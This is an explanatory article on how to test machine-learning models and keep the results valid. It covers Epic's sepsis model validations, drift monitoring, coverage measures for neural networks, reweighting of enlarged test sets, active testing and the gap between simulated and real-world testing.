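Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

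Wong and colleagues measured the AUC of Epic's sepsis prediction model, which is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that they found 63%, while Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%.

The figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers were measuring different things. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise definition and "not the one that is clinically meaningful". The researchers also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, which may be correct but come too late to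 be useful.

2 Minute Medicine's *external validation shows epic sepsis model is a poor predictor of sepsis* notes that Michigan's data all came from one academic medical centre. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. Hospitals that relied on either Epic's figure or Michigan's could therefore have badly misjudged how well the model worked on their own patients.

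A later study compared hospitals to find out why. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A higher rate of sepsis can't explain this by itself. The AUC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, which doesn't change if only the sizes of the two groups change. The patients within the groups must also have differed, or the hospitals must have recorded their condition differently. For example, seriously ill cancer patients without sepsis may have records similar to those of patients with it.

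Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same coefficients everywhere, while the second is trained on each hospital's data. Epic also switched to a widely accepted clinical definition of sepsis and a more flexible type of model.

The new version of Epic's sepsis model did better, with an AUC between 82% and 92% in a study of 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic changed several things at once, so the improvement doesn't show how much local training helped. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

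According to TechTarget, a review of 22 independent studies published up to August 2025 on Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 65% for the sepsis model. Michigan's result was close to that average, but nobody could have known this from one hospital's data.

### How long a test result stays valid

How long a test result stays valid depends on whether the conditions of use change. It may become useless the day a hospital replaces its scanners, or remain accurate for years if nothing important changes. Developers therefore have to watch for changes while the system is in use.

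The most direct method is to label some recent cases and count the errors. If the car maker draws random frames from its fleet every month, it needs about 310 independent frames to have an 80% chance of noticing that the detector's error rate has doubled from 2.5% to 5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Labeling that many is practical, but a year of monthly checks has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so the car maker should check a larger sample after a bad month before withdrawing the product. The method is too slow for very rare failures, because noticing that a runway detector's miss rate has doubled from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000 takes about 160,000 approaches.

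Schweighofer and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs when labels are too expensive. A neural network first reduces each image to a short list of numbers. A statistical test then compares each number's distribution in recent data with its distribution in the original test data, using the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

They justify this with a bound. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, the error rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs:

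$$|e_P-e_Q|\le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$$

In the rainier country, the distance is 0.30 if the images within each cell haven't changed. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore 32.5%, while the actual rate is 6.15%. If a new camera leaves a recognisable pattern in every image, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even if the detector works just as well as before.

Many shifts are harmless, so Schweighofer and colleagues want an alarm to trigger a check on newly labelled data to see whether performance has fallen.

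A change in how often each answer occurs may be visible in the model's own output. If the sepsis alarm flags a share $s$ of patients with sepsis, a share $q$ of the others and a share $r$ of all patients, the share who have sepsis is

$$\pi=\frac{r-q}{s-q}$$

If $s$ is 80% and $q$ is 10%, a fall in alarms from 17% to 11.4% of patients implies that the share with sepsis has fallen from 10% to 2%. But the formula gives the wrong answer if $s$ or $q$ has changed, for example because the hospital has opened a cancer ward.

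The kind of change determines what developers need to test again:

| Event | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| A new country, hospital or type of sensor | Test on random labelled cases from the new setting before release |
| An alarm from the input monitor | Label a recent sample, and run a full test if errors have increased |
| A new definition of the correct answer | Relabel the existing test cases and calculate the score again |
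| A retrained or updated model | Test the new version on new cases from the whole domain |

Retraining requires a new test of the whole domain because a network can lose old abilities when it learns from new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A detector retrained to handle snow may become worse in rain. Schweighofer and colleagues add that a statistical test applies only to the exact parameters tested, so any change to the model invalidates the guarantee.

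Repeated testing also makes a bad model more likely to pass by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest the fallback procedure, which divides the permitted 5% risk of such a pass among the planned versions in advance. Suppose three versions get 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%. If the first passes at 2.5%, its share carries over and the second version's limit rises to 4%. If the first fails, the second version's limit stays at 1.5%.

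Frequent updates require more test cases per version if the developer limits the total chance of wrongly passing an inadequate model. A developer who plans 50 versions and splits a 5% limit equally among them can allow only a 0.1% chance of error for each. If the requirement is 90% accuracy and the model's true accuracy is 94%, an 80% chance of passing then takes about 790 test cases, compared with 300 when the full 5% applies to a single version.

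## Whether coverage measures find the inputs on which models fail

Testing a model in every new setting takes labelled data, so developers would like to know in advance where it is likely to fail. Supporters of coverage measures suggest looking for gaps in the data. They make two claims that are easy to confuse: that a model does worse on combinations of conditions missing from its training data, and that a test set covering more combinations reveals more failures. The first claim has better evidence, though much of it comes from small experiments.

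### The rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tested the claim about training data on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images. They then tested it on 1,000 other upright images and on 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation. Four factors described each image:

- The digit, from 0 to 9.
- Whether the digit has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do.
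- The average pixel value, in four groups.
- The image's region on a map of all the images.

Cody and colleagues made the map with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers and rebuild them from it. They trained it on upright digits, reduced its 32 numbers per image to two, and divided the resulting square into 25 regions, so that images with similar compressed forms fall into the same region.

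Four factors form six pairs, so each image has six combinations of two values. An image counts as uncovered if at least one of them never occurs among the upright images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright combinations missing from the rotated images | Rotated combinations missing from the upright images | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
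| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 2% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 17% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 21% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 32% | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle. The difference is most useful at 15 degrees, where the network still worked well. It got 19% of the uncovered images wrong but 4% of the covered ones, so a tester would find errors almost five times as fast among the uncovered images.

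But most of the errors fell on images whose combinations were all familiar. The uncovered images contained only about 7% of all errors at 15 degrees, and about a quarter of the 5,600 errors at 45 degrees.

Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on the third column, which rises from 0% to 28% as accuracy falls from 99% to 17%. This is an odd measure to use, because it counts the familiar combinations that the test set lacks rather than the unfamiliar ones it contains. Suppose developers trained the pedestrian detector on all four combinations of day or night and dry weather or rain, then tested it only on dry days. The measure would be 75%, but the error rate would be only about 1%. The fourth column does count unfamiliar combinations, but it stays between 5% and 10% for every rotation while accuracy falls. The share of uncovered images tracks the fall in accuracy better, since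 it rises at every step.

The experiment has other limits. The test sets differ only in their rotation angle, so the angle itself, or anything that rises steadily with it, will correlate with the errors. The correlation appeared only with the map region, which Cody and colleagues added because they knew they would rotate the images, but developers often don't know in advance what will change. Two of the factors come from the correct answer, so developers couldn't calculate this coverage for unlabelled images. MNIST is also a small, simple data set.

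The map region wasn't enough by itself either. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there was uncovered, the difference in accuracy shrank, and at 75 and 90 degrees it reversed.

Cody and colleagues also tried using the gaps to improve the network. Further training on uncovered images alone didn't raise its accuracy at 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Adding 50 or 100 such images to a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. They suggest that these images may be edge cases, which don't improve average performance. Adding images chosen by the looser, region-based rule did help.

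### Aircraft in photographs

Images with real labels for place, time and season are a better test. Lanus and Freeman describe a model that recognises aircraft in overhead images. After training on images from Southern California, it did worse in Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did no worse in the south. Lanus, Lee and Freeman reported in 2024 slides that the northern images contained 98% of the combinations in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88% of those in the northern ones.

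Based on the amount of data, one would have expected the opposite result, since *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a slide deck from the Systems Engineering Research Center, gives about 22,000 images for the south and 10,000 for the north. But this is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have had an even chance of picking the right direction.

The satellite experiments in which Lanus and Freeman left out one combination at a time were better controlled. The slides give p-values for the effect of leaving out each factor's values:

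| Factor | Share of detections that were correct | Share of aircraft found |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape type | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.149 | 0.038 |
| Maximum viewing angle | 0.641 | 0.239 |

With a Bonferroni correction for five factors, the significance threshold is 1%, and only landscape type and hour of day remain significant. A control analysis found no significant difference, which suggests that the affected test images weren't simply harder for every model. So a gap in coverage of landscape type is a good reason to expect failures, while a gap in viewing angle may not matter.

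*AVOIDDS* (2023), a study of models that detect other aircraft from a plane, compared a model trained on all regions and times of day with one trained on fewer. Both did about equally well around Palo Alto, but the second did much worse in regions missing from its training data and in the late afternoon. The first model's performance still varied between aircraft types in its training data, probably because a Boeing 737 is much larger than a Cessna. Filling a gap in the training data can remove one cause of failure, but some conditions remain harder than others.

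#### A comparison that group size can distort

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for a link between coverage and errors in six public data sets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained classifiers on 80% of the cases and split the rest into those classified correctly and those misclassified. They then calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. The two groups differed in almost every comparison.

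But a small group will usually contain fewer combinations than a large one. The rice data set has 3,810 cases, so a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 700 test cases right and 60 wrong. The 60 would lack more of the training combinations even if the errors were random. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference between the groups grows with accuracy, which group size alone would produce. A fair comparison would set the 60 errors against random groups of 60 correct cases.

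They mainly wanted to know whether a learned representation makes coverage more informative. They used metric learning, which transforms the data so that cases from different classes lie further apart. The best transformation increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant change in five, and reduced it in three, all on rice data. They fitted the transformations to all the data, including the correct answers for the test cases, which developers wouldn't have for new inputs.

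### Whether covering pairs reveals more failures

To measure how many failures a test set misses, you have to know where all the failures are. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, found them within a limited set of distortions by running every combination. They took 1,500 questions about pictures and distorted each picture in five ways, such as blur, at four strengths. They also distorted the wording of each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four strengths, which gives 400 joint distortions per question. In total, they collected 2.6 million answers from four models.

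They then considered only questions that a model had answered correctly without distortion and with each of the 40 distortions of the picture or the wording alone. For the two strongest models, both from the Qwen family, 26% to 29% of these questions failed under at least one joint distortion, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests failed. Wan and Wang calculated how many of the affected questions testers would discover with 25 joint tests per question:

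| How testers choose the 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of factor values | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| Where other models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

Covering pairs beat random choice by 9 to 13 percentage points. But testers who tried the strongest distortions first would have found more failures, and testers with records of other models' failures would have found even more. The four factors were the type and strength of each distortion. If two of their values had always been enough to trigger a failure, the covering arrays would have found every affected question. The arrays missed more than 40% of these questions, so the interaction rule that supports testing pairs in conventional software is much weaker here.

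Testing with the strongest distortions also missed some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 joint tests at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed under some other combination. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance can't explain most of the failures. They used artificial distortions and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may fail less often or on different tests.

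### Coverage inside a network

Another line of research measures coverage of the network itself. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which borrows the idea of code coverage from conventional software. A tester calculates it as follows:

1. Run each test input through the network and record every neuron's output.
2. Scale the outputs in each layer to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input.
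4. Divide the number of covered neurons by the total.

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same outputs give a coverage of 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

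Published coverage figures vary just as widely. In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 58% to 84% of the neurons, depending on the network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports that some failures were still undiscovered when coverage reached 100%.

#### Li's objection

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that researchers had misinterpreted their successes with coverage measures. Many had tested the measures with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Later measures divide the possible neuron outputs into many small parts. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, while natural images were very sparse in it. A search for adversarial examples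 will therefore find plenty, whether or not coverage guides it.

Early experiments with natural images found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network got wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises the researchers' explanation that coverage measures may be too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for natural errors, which are rare.

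Larger studies also found little support for neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, using a method designed to increase coverage. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and found a correlation of −0.54 between a more elaborate coverage measure and the share of adversarial images in a set. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

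These three studies concern adversarial examples, so they are weak evidence about natural inputs, such as what a pedestrian detector sees on a wet night. They don't settle the question for adversarial examples either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2023) cites studies that found a positive correlation when adversarial inputs were present, but no significant correlation for natural inputs.

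Goldman and Tsotsos argue that even a better version of neuron coverage might fail, because a test set that activates most neurons covers much of what the network learned in training but may share the training set's biases. If neither set contains snow, the test images can activate every neuron without showing how the network performs in snow.

#### Why Cody's reply doesn't refute Li

Cody and colleagues say their results on rotated digits "clearly falsify" Li's early experiments on natural images. They argue that this rebuttal is valid because describing the data directly is equivalent to measuring coverage at a network's input layer.

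But the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how much of a classifier's internal activity a test set covers. Cody and colleagues compared two sets of images by a few written properties and a map from a separate network, and never examined the classifier's neurons. Their factors also differ from the classifier's inputs, which are pixel values, and they avoided combinations of pixel values as meaningless. They compared test sets at increasing angles, while Li's argument concerns natural images in general. Both findings can be true, because internal coverage may be a poor guide to ordinary errors even if unfamiliar combinations of properties are a useful warning.

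### Surprise and diversity

Some measures that do use a network's internal activity have worked better. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced measures of how surprising an input is. Testers record the neuron outputs for the training data, then calculate how far a new input's outputs are from those recorded. An image of a pedestrian under an umbrella, for example, might produce outputs unlike those for any training image.

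Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, tested 11 measures on natural images, using six data sets and nine networks. Surprise helped rank images so that testers could examine likely errors first. Two simpler measures, which detect neuron outputs outside their usual range, also helped and took less computation. The results depended heavily on the measures' settings, so testers can't assume that a setting that worked on one network will work on another.

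*NPC* (2022) also reports a measure that responds to natural errors. The measure follows the paths of neurons that matter most to a decision instead of counting neurons one by one. Li's negative result therefore doesn't apply to every internal measure.

Surprise and the uncovered digits both come from comparing a single input with the training data, and testers can use either to decide which inputs to check first. A coverage score for a whole test set is less informative because it doesn't show which inputs are likely to fail or how many do.

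Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a test set of only edge cases may reveal many failures and still have low coverage. They criticise a measure that Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, based on how widely neuron outputs vary. Suppose two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, a variance of 100. Adding inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so testing more inputs lowers the score. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

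Kim and colleagues are more positive about input domain coverage, reporting that it correlates strongly with finding faults. The measure resembles Cody's map. A network compresses the inputs into a few learned features, and testers count the combinations of those features that occur.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as finding a fault. Aghababaeyan et al. group similar errors and count the groups rather than the individual errors, because many errors can have the same cause. If a detector misses 50 pedestrians in low sun, all 50 misses may come from one fault, so ten misses in ten different situations may reveal more faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage measures, which makes it hard to compare their reported successes.

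### When a gap is a warning

For a particular combination of conditions, it matters which data set has the gap. The pedestrian detector's small training and test sets, with three factors each, contain an example of every case:

| Conditions | In the training data | In the test data | What the developers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day, street lamps | Yes | Yes | They have a result for familiar conditions |
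| Dry night, street lamps | Yes | No | They have no result, and no special reason to expect failures |
| Rainy night, street lamps | No | Yes | They have a result, which is better evidence than the gap |
| Rainy night, no street lamps | No | No | They have no result, and some reason to expect failures |

A gap in the training data is a serious warning if the missing factor has affected this model or similar ones before, as landscape type did in the satellite images. Without such evidence the warning is weaker, because the factor may be as harmless as the satellite's viewing angle. Developers with limited time should therefore test a rainy night without street lamps before a dry night with them.

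A gap in the test data alone doesn't show whether the model fails there. The test results would be the same whether the detector missed none of the pedestrians on dry nights with street lamps or a fifth of them. Training images from those nights make failure less likely but don't rule it out. For example, the digit classifier got half of the covered images wrong at 45 degrees.

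## What the test set measures after cases are added to fill gaps

Developers can fill a gap in their test data by adding cases. This gives them a result for the missing conditions, but it also changes the mix of conditions in the test set, so the overall score no longer measures the same thing.

### The gap-filling loop

The DLR study of VerticalCAS ends with a list of combinations that contain no data, and Stefani and colleagues propose working through such a list until nothing is missing. Including the labelling and the test itself, the loop runs as follows:

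1. Compare the test set with the required combinations and list the missing ones.
2. Translate each missing combination into a concrete scenario, such as two aircraft 400 feet apart with 15 seconds left.
3. Simulate the scenario, or collect real cases that match it.
4. Determine the correct answer for each new case.
5. Run the model and record its errors.
6. Measure the coverage again, and repeat until every combination has a case.

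The fourth step takes almost no work in a simulator, which already has the pedestrian's position. With photographs, someone has to draw the bounding boxes by hand.

To create a scenario in the second step, testers must choose a single point from the range of conditions that a combination covers. If they always choose the middle of each range, the model is never tested near the edges. Wiesbrock avoids this by drawing values at random from each range.

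In DLR's companion study, Stefani and colleagues add another check before this loop. They compare the proportions of each parameter with their target, and look for missing combinations only when the proportions are right. They use this order because correcting the proportions means adding data, which changes the combinations in the set and makes any earlier list of gaps out of date.

Filling empty combinations can distort proportions that were right, whereas adding cases to correct the proportions never lowers the coverage, because new cases can't remove data from a combination. Developers therefore need to check the proportions again after the last addition, or correct for any distortion in the calculation.

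### What 270 extra images do to the score

Suppose the makers of the pedestrian detector think 30 images of night rain are too few and add 270 more. The detector fails on 20% of the new images, as it did on the old ones.

| Cell | Images before | Images after | Errors after | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 700 | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Day, rain | 150 | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Night, dry | 120 | 120 | 6 | 5% |
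| Night, rain | 30 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,270 | 79 | 6.2% |

The overall error rate has risen from 2.5% to 6.2%, although nobody has changed the detector. If the next version makes half as many errors in every cell, its error rate on the new set will be 3.1%. Anyone who compares this with the old 2.5% will think the detector has become worse.

DLR's two measures of proportion give conflicting results for the enlarged set. Night images now make up 33% of it instead of 15%, and rain images 35% instead of 18%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence mainly penalises conditions that the data lack, so it is only about 0.08 for night and 0.07 for rain, which Stefani and colleagues would rate as good. Cramér's V is about 0.5 for both, which clearly fails. Stefani and colleagues require a parameter to pass on both measures, so the enlarged set would fail.

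The makers could restore the natural proportions by also adding images of the other conditions. For 300 images of night rain to make up 3% of the test set, the set would need 10,000 images, so the makers would have to add 9,000 instead of 270.

#### Reweighting

It is much cheaper to keep the 1,270 images and correct the calculation. If the detector makes $k_c$ errors on the $n_c$ images in a cell, and the cell's share of use is $q_c$, the estimate for the whole domain is

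$$\hat e_Q=\sum_c q_c\,\frac{k_c}{n_c}$$

For the enlarged set, this is 0.70 × 7/700 + 0.15 × 6/150 + 0.12 × 6/120 + 0.03 × 60/300, which is 2.5% again. This calculation weights each image by $q_c\,n/n_c$, where $n$ is the size of the whole set, so an image of night rain counts as 0.127 images and any other image as 1.27.

The additional images make the result for night rain much more precise. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, falls from 7.3 percentage points with 30 images ($\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/30}$) to 2.3 points with 300.

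The overall estimate gains less. If the shares of use are known exactly, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_c q_c^2\,\frac{e_c(1-e_c)}{n_c}}$$

The standard error of the overall estimate falls from 0.48 to 0.43 points. Adding 270 random images instead would have reduced it by the same amount, but only about eight of them would have shown night rain, so the standard error for night rain would still have been about 6.5 points.

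Reweighting can also make an estimate less precise. If a test set built for coverage contained only ten images of dry days, those ten would represent 70% of all driving. They alone would contribute a standard error of 2.2 points.

Wiesbrock suggests reweighting for test sets that developers chose by combinatorial methods. Sorting existing cases into the cells of a domain model takes less work than collecting a new representative set. But he warns that reweighting changes significance levels. The ordinary binomial test counts every case equally, so testers can't apply it to a weighted score.

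### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

The weights have to come from outside the enlarged set, because 24% of its images show night rain, which is more than its share of driving. The makers can take the weights from the original random sample, but only if they recorded how each image entered the set. If night rain actually makes up 6% of driving and dry days 67%, the true error rate is 3.1%, but weights based on a 3% share for night rain will still give 2.5%.

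Reweighting can't make up for a cell with no test cases. If the set contained no night rain, the other three cells would contribute 1.9 percentage points, and the overall error rate could be anything from 1.9% to 4.9%, depending on the error rate in night rain. Wiesbrock therefore requires test data for every class that occurs in the domain with a non-negligible probability. This coverage is needed even to calculate just the average error rate from a set that isn't random.

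A single case in a cell meets this requirement but hardly helps. With one image of night rain, the estimate would be either 1.9% or 4.9%, depending on whether the detector got that image right.

The most serious problem arises when the added cases differ from natural ones in the same cell. Suppose the makers collected the 270 new images in heavy downpours on unlit roads, and the detector failed on 40% of them. The cell's measured error rate would be 38%, and the reweighted total would be 3.0%. If they had instead collected images on which the detector had already failed, the cell's rate would be 92% and the total 4.7%.

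Testers can check for this problem by comparing the random images in a cell with the added ones. A difference between 20% of 30 images and 40% of 270 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the makers would have good reason to suspect the downpours. They could then divide the cell by rain intensity and the presence of street lamps, and find each part's share. With so few random images, though, the comparison will miss smaller differences.

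### Choosing cases by how likely the model is to fail

Testers can look for failures and still get an unbiased estimate if they know the probability of choosing each case. Suppose the car maker has a random pool of 100,000 unlabelled frames from its fleet and can label only 1,000 of them. A second model marks 10,000 frames as suspicious. The detector fails on 2,000 of these and on 500 of the other 90,000, but the testers don't know this.

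The testers draw 500 frames at random from each group. They can expect about 100 failures among the suspicious frames and about 2.8 among the others. Without a correction, they would report an error rate of about 10%. But each suspicious frame had a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn, so it represents 20 frames, while each of the others represents 180. The expected total is 100 × 20 + 2.8 × 180, or about 2,500 failures, which gives the correct rate of 2.5%.

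The standard error is 0.35 points, compared with 0.49 for 1,000 frames drawn at random. A random sample would have to be twice as large to be as precise, and a random sample of 1,000 frames would contain only about 25 failures for the developers to study.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed this idea into a method that chooses one case at a time and can use the labels collected so far. A surrogate, a separate model that predicts the correct answers, estimates how badly the tested model will do on each remaining case. The testers then draw the next case at random, with a higher probability for cases where they expect a larger loss. If there are $N$ cases in the pool and they label $M$ of them, the loss on the $m$-th case gets the weight

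$$w_m=1+\left(\frac{u_m}{p_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $p_m$ is the probability with which they chose that case, and $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability it would have had in a plain random draw from the remaining cases. The estimate is the average of the weighted losses. If all remaining cases are equally likely, the two probabilities are the same and every weight is 1. If a case was twice as likely as in a plain draw and the pool is much larger than the number of labels, its weight is about one half.

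The method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. Without the weights, the estimates were clearly too pessimistic.

A poor surrogate doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make it less precise than random sampling. This happened when Kossen and colleagues selected a neural network's test cases using the network's own uncertainty, because such a network can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, worked better as the surrogate on the same data because it made different mistakes. The researchers also gave every case a minimum probability of selection, since otherwise a case that the surrogate wrongly rated as safe could get a very large weight.

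#### Later methods

In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) wanted to find as many failures as possible while still estimating accuracy. Their method, DeepEST, draws its first case at random. Each later draw has an 80% chance of coming from cases that look likely to fail, based on those already chosen, and a 20% chance of being any remaining case. The signs of a likely failure are low confidence, distance from the training data, or both. In their experiments, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as an earlier sampling method with the same number of labels, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods, and the team's five new ones beat the older ones in almost all settings.

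Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. They build the surrogate by giving a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt, and never update it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. The estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling. Testers normally run the test only once, so the paper also provides a way to estimate the error from a single run. Intervals meant to contain the true error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time, so they were somewhat too narrow.

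Active testing did badly on one combination of model and data set, and Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to many wrong labels. In the fleet example, mislabeling one frame from the apparently safe group would make the calculation count 180 errors that don't exist.

According to Berrada and colleagues, *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) instead uses the labels only to improve the surrogate, then averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. The surrogate's errors therefore go directly into the estimate, so Berrada and colleagues prefer weighting when the surrogate is crude.

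All these methods estimate the error rate on the pool. If the pool is a random sample of the domain, the estimate also applies to the domain. But the methods select cases only from the pool, so searching recordings from a dry summer won't show how the detector performs in snow.

### Where the added cases come from

Developers can fill a gap in several ways, which differ in how well the new cases represent their cell.

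| Source | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| New drives | Real images of exactly the missing conditions | A few drives yield many similar images |
| Recordings from the field | The images come from actual use | The search may favour hard or easy cases |
| Simulation | Any condition is possible, and the labels are free | The model may react differently to simulated images |
| Edited photographs | They are cheap and keep a real background | The edits may leave out effects that matter |

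Field recordings are the best source for reweighting if the car maker searches only for the conditions that define the cell. A fleet that records a million frames a day will have about 30,000 from rainy nights, and the car maker can draw 270 of them at random. If it instead searches for moments when the driver braked hard, it will find more failures, but those images won't represent an ordinary rainy night. New drives are also unrepresentative, though less so, because someone chooses the roads and the time.

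Developers can quickly make many new test images by editing existing ones. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer classifier that must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees, where developers can rotate each X-ray one degree at a time. Rotating it both ways makes 30 new images, but they all show the same patient. Rotation is also easy to describe exactly. Turning a photograph of a dry street into a wet one is harder, because the edit has to include headlights reflecting off the road and drops on the lens.

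Another option is to train a generative model on the existing data and use it to produce new cases. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) did this for minority groups with few test cases in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* They report that their synthetic test sets gave better estimates of performance on these groups than the real test data alone. This is plausible because a result from 30 real cases is very noisy, and a generative model can also draw on data from the other groups. But this assumes that the minority group resembles the others in some ways, and the model can't reproduce an effect that occurs only in the minority group and is missing from the data.

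### Whether simulated results carry over to the road

A simulator that is easier than the real world lets a model pass tests it would fail on the road. Flaws in the simulated images can also confuse the model, and developers then waste time on failures that would never happen on the road. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of this problem. They cite evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to a physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver assistance system.

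Of the 235 studies, 76% propose a way to bring simulations closer to reality. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor image quality and the car's behavior. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even these studies don't establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's outcome. Without knowing that, we can't assume that a more realistic simulation gives more trustworthy results.

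*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared virtual tests with tests of a small physical car and found failures that appeared only in real conditions. The physical car also tended to keep to its lane less well than the simulated one, probably because of changing light, friction and mechanical delays. The study found that simulation can still help testers choose which physical tests to run. They take the scenarios that the model passed in simulation and repeat them on the physical car, starting with those where the model was least certain.

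*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should consider whether simulated rain is realistic and whether it affects perception as real rain does, as well as its stated intensity. Otherwise, a cell labelled "heavy rain" could be full of images that are much easier than images of real heavy rain.

Researchers often judge a simulator by how well its results correlate with real ones. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a common measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 if models that do better in simulation also do proportionally better in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which concerns robots, also assesses whether the simulator ranks control systems correctly and reproduces their patterns of failure.

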